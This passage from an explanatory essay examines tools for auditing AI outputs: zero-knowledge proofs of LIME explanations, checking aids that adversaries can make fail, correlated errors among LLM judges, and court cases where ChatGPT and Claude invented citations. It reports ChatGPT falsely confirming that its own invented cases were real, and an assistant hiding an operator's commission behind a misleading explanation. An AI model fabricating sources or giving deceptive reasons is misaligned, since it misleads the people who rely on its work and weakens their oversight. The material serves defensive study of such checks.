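- A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Someone who tries to prove a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing the check.

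A lender would use the system as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model and another to a secret random number. The settings for LIME are public or also committed.
2. A customer sends her application and a random number of her own.
3. The lender's program adds the two numbers and uses the sum to generate LIME's altered copies of the application. Neither side controls the sum, so the lender can't pick copies that lead to a convenient explanation.
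4. The program runs the model on the application and the copies, then fits LIME's formula to the decisions.
5. The lender sends the customer the decision, the explanation, and a proof that both came from the committed model by the prescribed steps.
6. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

Fitting the formula is the awkward step, because the program has to search for the best one. The proof only shows that the formula's score is within a small margin of the best possible score, which is easier to check than the search itself.

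The bouncer's trick no longer works under this system, because it requires a new classifier for each user and the lender has to use the same committed model for every decision and explanation. A customer can verify this without comparing her answer with anyone else's.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small models: neural networks with two layers of 16 units and forests of five or six decision trees. Generating a proof for a network took at most about 1.5 minutes with 300 altered copies per explanation. Checking the proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes. The software can't handle ordinary decimal numbers, so the researchers rounded the networks' numbers to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy on test data by about 1%.

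They also tried a variant called BorderLIME. Ordinary LIME reveals little about an application that is far from borderline, because every altered copy gets the same decision. BorderLIME first looks for the nearest case with a different decision and explains that one instead. Its explanations matched the networks at least as well as those of ordinary LIME, but producing a proof took longer, on average 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17 for the networks and 8.46 instead of 2.02 for the forests. Checking a proof still took less than half a second.

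### Correct but uninformative

The proof shows that the lender computed the explanation correctly, but not that the explanation gives the real reason the applicant was refused. The disguised lender in the previous section could commit to its classifier and run LIME on it as prescribed. LIME would still attribute the refusal to her repayments instead of her gender, and the proof would pass.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this. The system assumes that the model's structure is public, so a classifier built from two others and a detector might look suspicious. But a lender could probably train one ordinary network to imitate the combination.

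They suggest adding a proof of training, which *ZKBoost* (2026) defines as a proof that a committed model is the result of running a stated training procedure on a committed dataset. This would stop a lender from adding a hidden reward for innocent-looking explanations. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) pursues proofs of training for large language models.

The lender would still choose the training data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit with over 99% accuracy and be right less than 30% of the time on new cases. They studied properties such as accuracy and fairness, so we can only infer that a model could pass an audit of its explanations in the same way.

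Proving a property of the model has a similar limit. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a proof that a committed model's confidence scores are well calibrated on a reference dataset. This would be useful against a supplier who distorts many scores, but like other calibration tests, it would probably miss overconfidence about one rare kind of invoice.

Even an honest lender's explanation can be correct but uninformative. If postcodes closely track ethnicity, LIME may correctly identify the postcode as the deciding factor without showing that it stands in for ethnicity. Le Merrer and Trédan leave such stand-ins out of their analysis, so a classifier they would call legitimate could still use postcodes to discriminate by ethnicity.

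### Reasons written in prose

ExpProof can check whether a lender carried out LIME because LIME is a fixed series of steps. A language model follows no prescribed procedure when it writes a paragraph explaining its own answer. Sarkar (2024) calls such paragraphs "exoplanations" to stress that they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

Someone could prove that a particular model produced the paragraph, but this still takes a great deal of computation. According to *zkComposer* (2026), one existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response that the same machine had generated in 94.55 milliseconds, or about 1,560 times as long. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four vendors it examined offers such proofs, and that they require too much computation to be used for the largest models.

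If these proofs took less computation, a co-audit tool could presumably use them against some adversaries. It would catch someone who rewrote the explanation before it reached the screen, because the new text would no longer match the proof. It would also catch a supplier who secretly substituted another model. But if the operator had told the assistant to hide a commission, the proof would only confirm that the assistant wrote the misleading explanation. *Beyond Training* describes proofs that keep the model's inputs private, so the instruction could stay hidden.

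Comparing decisions across cases also works badly when the explanations are written in prose. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose checking whether cases with the same explanation get the same decision. They find that the check needs more cases as the number of different explanations grows. A language model seldom writes the same paragraph twice, so a reviewer would have almost nothing to compare.

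Reasons in prose usually don't imply the decision either. If an assistant recommends a cleaning company because it charges less than one competitor, that reason doesn't commit the assistant to recommending every company that charges less than that competitor. Le Merrer and Trédan note that contradictions can't expose a lie when the reason doesn't imply the decision. They add that recommending one thing doesn't rule out recommending another, so two different recommendations may not conflict.

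### Where co-audit differs from the nightclub

The bouncer problem is about why a service made a decision, and its impossibility proof assumes that the user has only the decision and the reason given for it. A co-audit reviewer can often check the output itself, so the proof doesn't apply to a clerk who can add up an invoice. If the total is wrong, she can reject it without knowing whether the assistant's explanation was a lie or an honest mistake.

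Some checking aids don't depend on a secret model. ColDeco, for example, uses fixed rules to derive its descriptions from the generated code. Anyone who has the code and the rules can produce the description again and compare it with the original, so they don't need a zero-knowledge proof.

A reviewer who has only a recommendation to judge is closer to the guest at the club, but unlike the guest, she can usually question the assistant as often as she likes. Suppose the assistant recommends company A over company B and says A is cheaper. She could swap the names on the two quotes, leave everything else unchanged and ask again. If the assistant still recommends A, which is now more expensive, price wasn't the deciding reason. The two requests form an incoherent pair, with the company's name as the forbidden feature.

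This test is an inference from the bouncer problem, and it has weaknesses that the nightclub version doesn't. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so she would have to ask several times with each version of the quotes. The assistant might also have information about the companies' real prices and detect the swap. She also has to suspect that the name affects the answer, because swapping names wouldn't reveal a preference for, say, companies that use a particular payment service.

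## When an attacked co-audit tool is worse than none

A reviewer who can't tell whether a checking aid has been compromised might do better without it. Even if the aid helps her catch more errors overall, it can also help an adversary get his errors past her.

### A cost comparison

Suppose an assistant makes 80 ordinary errors in a year, and an adversary plants another 20. Without a tool, the reviewer catches half of each kind. With the tool, she catches 80% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of the planted ones, because the adversary knows what the tool overlooks. (All of these numbers are invented.)

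| | Ordinary errors missed | Planted errors missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| With the tool | 16 | 18 | 34 |

The tool cuts the total by about a third, so anyone who measured only the total would recommend it. But the reviewer now misses 18 planted errors instead of 10. If an ordinary error costs 1 and a planted error costs k, the tool does net harm when

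16 + 18k > 40 + 10k, or k > 3

A planted error could easily cost more than three times as much as an ordinary one. An ordinary slip might misstate an invoice by a few pounds, but an adversary picks an error that pays him, such as a changed bank account number.

The threshold depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only 2 of the 100 errors were planted, the tool would prevent 29.4 ordinary misses and add 0.8 planted ones, so a planted error would have to do about 37 times as much harm as an ordinary one before the tool was worse than none. Attacks are a greater risk for an office that pays invoices from strangers than for someone summarising her own notes.

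The argument has three premises: the tool helps with ordinary errors, people do worse with a failing tool than with none, and the adversary can make the tool fail where he wants.

### People with a failing aid

The best evidence on the first two premises comes from medicine, where the aids failed without any attack. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites a large screening study in which radiologists read mammograms no better with software that marks suspicious areas than without it. A tool like that has no benefit to offset the errors an attacker plants.

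The paper also reviews laboratory experiments in which software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms helped people when it was right. But when it failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong area, people missed more cancers than they did with no software. In the paper's own experiments, 152 people without medical training saw a message beside the mammogram instead of a mark on it, and still relied on it too much. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only to warn of cancer. This suggests that a tool is riskier if it also declares items clean, because an attacker who suppresses a warning then makes the tool show an explicit all-clear.

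Experts also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An attacker who leaves a good tool alone until the stakes are high would create much the same situation.

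That study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a comparison with unaided performance, from a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. Bad advice doesn't always do that much damage, though. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors, but the improvement was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

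The third premise is the least certain. Attacks on confidence scores and citations have worked on models, but there seems to be no study of how many planted errors reviewers catch with and without a co-audit tool. The 10% in the example could be far too low. If reviewers using the tool caught more than half of the planted errors, it would help against both kinds of error.

### What a person can compare

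How much a bad aid misleads someone depends on what else they can see. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) analyse this for classifiers in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer. Most research on such attacks assumes that people see only the input. Vadillo and colleagues study what happens when people can also see the output and an explanation.

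Suppose an invoice is for £4,900. The table adapts their main cases to an assistant that reports the total.

| Output | Explanation | What comparing the two reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Right (£4,900) | Wrong: "the sum of the delivery charges" | Possibly nothing, but she may act on the wrong reason |
| Wrong (£9,400) | Supports the output: "the total line reads £9,400" | Nothing |
| Wrong (£9,400) | Fits neither figure: "the total line reads £2,000" | An obvious mismatch |
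| Wrong (£9,400) | Fits both figures: "taken from the total line" | Nothing |

In the second and fourth cases, the reviewer has to look at the invoice to find the error. Vadillo and colleagues point out that explanations make possible some deceptions that would otherwise be impossible, because an expert who would have rejected a wrong answer on its own may accept it after reading a plausible reason. They also describe an attack that exploits the person's mistake. If a doctor has misread a scan that the model classified correctly, the adversary can alter the scan so that the model's output matches her mistake.

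Vadillo and colleagues expect any of these attacks to work on people who know nothing about the subject. To mislead people with some knowledge, the explanation has to fit what they recognise. The scheme defines experts as people who notice wrong outputs, so an adversary can mislead them only with ambiguous cases. Vadillo and colleagues didn't test this on anyone, and the radiologists' results suggest that real experts are less reliable than the definition assumes.

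In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), the reviewer is an image analyst who generally can't see that someone has altered an image, so she relies on an explanation map to show which parts influenced the classifier. In one of the paper's examples, the map reveals the attack, but in another the adversary has manipulated the map too, and it shows nothing suspicious. McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing the map with a model that predicts where people would look, but they note that adversaries can attack those models as well. The short paper sets out research questions and reports no results with users.

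### Independence between an output and its check

A second check adds little if it fails on the same items as the first. An output and its check are *independent* if the check is no more likely to fail on items where the output is wrong than on other items. In that case,

P(output wrong and check fails) = P(output wrong) × P(check fails)

Suppose an assistant and its checker each misread 10% of invoices. If their errors are independent, both misread the same invoice in 1% of cases. That rises to 10% if they always misread the same invoices, and the checker then catches none of the assistant's errors.

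Language models often make the same mistakes, so a model that checks answers against its own will pass the wrong answers it shares. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

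Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. Each judge decides which of two responses is better. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.206, so they provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges (10 / 2.85). Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so they provided only as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. They were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

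A more independent panel isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weaker ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made many of the same errors.

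An adversary can make two components fail together even if they normally have nothing in common. For example, he could send an invoice in a real supplier's name with his own bank account number on it. The assistant copies the number. A second model, from another company, compares it with the invoice, finds that it matches and approves it. Both models read the invoice correctly, but the check fails because they rely on the same false document.

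A second model might ignore a planted instruction that the first one followed, and an injection filter might remove it. Neither helps with a false bank account number, and a cryptographic proof that the models ran as promised wouldn't help either.

Testing the models' independence in advance may not reveal the danger. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a vulnerable group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

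### Asking the AI whether it is right

Gordon and colleagues' first design principle is not to rely only on a language model to audit itself. Their example is a New York lawyer who used ChatGPT for a court filing and cited cases it had made up. When he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were and that he could find them in reputable legal databases. The check failed without any attack, because it came from the same model that had made the error and ChatGPT had no independent source to check the cases against.

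Gordon and colleagues write that the lawyer filed the document after this reassurance, but the order of events is disputed. According to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023), his first affidavit suggested that he had asked before filing, but he later said he had asked only after the court demanded an explanation, when he already suspected that the main case was invented. The judge found that the change damaged his credibility. The case shows that ChatGPT confirmed its own inventions, but not that the confirmation persuaded anyone. *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023) records a sanction of $5,000.

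Checking with several companies' models didn't stop a California lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, from filing an opening brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated. The appeal court's 2025 opinion, published by FindLaw, records that he improved his briefs with ChatGPT, ran them through other AI platforms to check for errors, and filed them without reading the results. The court fined him $10,000. Mixon, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, names the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok. It is unclear what Mostafavi asked them to check, so the case doesn't show how well they would detect a fake quotation if asked directly.

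### What the adversary has to control

One way to compare checks is by what an adversary would need to control to defeat them.

| Check | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model again | Whatever misled it the first time | Almost none |
| Running the code | Code that passes the reviewer's tests, or false data | Writing tests with known answers |
| Data-flow analysis | An error that leaves the pattern of values looking normal, or false data | Building or learning a tool |
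| A second model | A document that both models read, or an error that both make | Another model run |
| A separate source | Control of both the document and the source | Finding and consulting it |
| A second person | Deceiving both people, or tampering with an aid that both use | Another person's time |

Running code gives a result that doesn't depend on what the model claims about the code. But the misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed the few tests that people wrote, and even a correct program gives a wrong total if the invoice it adds up is false. Data-flow analysis traces which values a program uses to produce a result. ColDeco uses it to group rows. Gordon and colleagues point out that existing debuggers for spreadsheet formulas can also serve as co-audit tools, which would save the work of building new ones. They give no catch rates for either check.

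A separate source is a strong check if the adversary can't alter it. In the New York case, the clerk of the court said to have issued one invented decision confirmed that it wasn't authentic. Its docket number belonged to a different case. For the false invoice, the reviewer could compare the account number with the one she used last year, or phone the supplier. The phone number has to come from her own records because the adversary may have put his own on the invoice.

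A second person can catch what the first one missed. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) cites experiments in which two people missed fewer cancers than one, but notes that using two doubles the number of radiologists needed. The second person can miss errors too. Mostafavi's opponents had every reason to look for flaws in his briefs, but they apparently didn't notice the fabrications until the court raised them.

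People also have to repeat the check when the output changes. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a human law clerk found invented quotations in a brief that Claude had written. When the lawyer told Claude to correct them, it invented more, and he filed the new version without having anyone review it.

### The case for keeping the aid

In the invented example, the reviewer would miss 24 more ordinary errors without the tool. Those errors are sure to occur, whereas an attack may never come. Real tools can also help substantially. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* tested software that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. Doctors accepted the software's detection of 78 of the 117 lesions (67%) they had missed without it. Their detection rates imply 219 misses in total, so the 117 are probably only those that the software marked.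 If so, the software helped the doctors find a little over a third of all the lesions they had missed.

The software missed 13 lesions, and at least one reader found 12 of them. People can only make up for the software's gaps if they keep looking for themselves. Kunar therefore tested showing the marks only after people had searched the mammogram. They missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared immediately, without raising more false alarms. When the marks were optional, people used them in only 34% of trials, so a tool should probably show its results automatically once the reviewer has made her own judgement. But people may search less carefully if they know the marks are coming. In an eye-tracking study that Kunar cites, readers looked at less of the image before seeing the marks than they did when there would be no marks.

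Another option is to use two reviewers and give only one of them the tool. The table uses the catch rates from the invented example and assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent. The independence assumption is optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

| Reviewers | Ordinary errors missed | Planted errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| One without the tool | 40 | 10 |
| One with the tool | 16 | 18 |
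| Two with the tool | 3.2 | 16.2 |
| One with and one without | 8 | 9 |
| Two without the tool | 20 | 5 |

Two people with the tool miss more planted errors than one person without it. If only one of them has the tool, the pair misses fewer errors of each kind than either person would alone. An office that can't check everything twice could have the second person check only the items that an adversary would profit from changing, such as new bank details.
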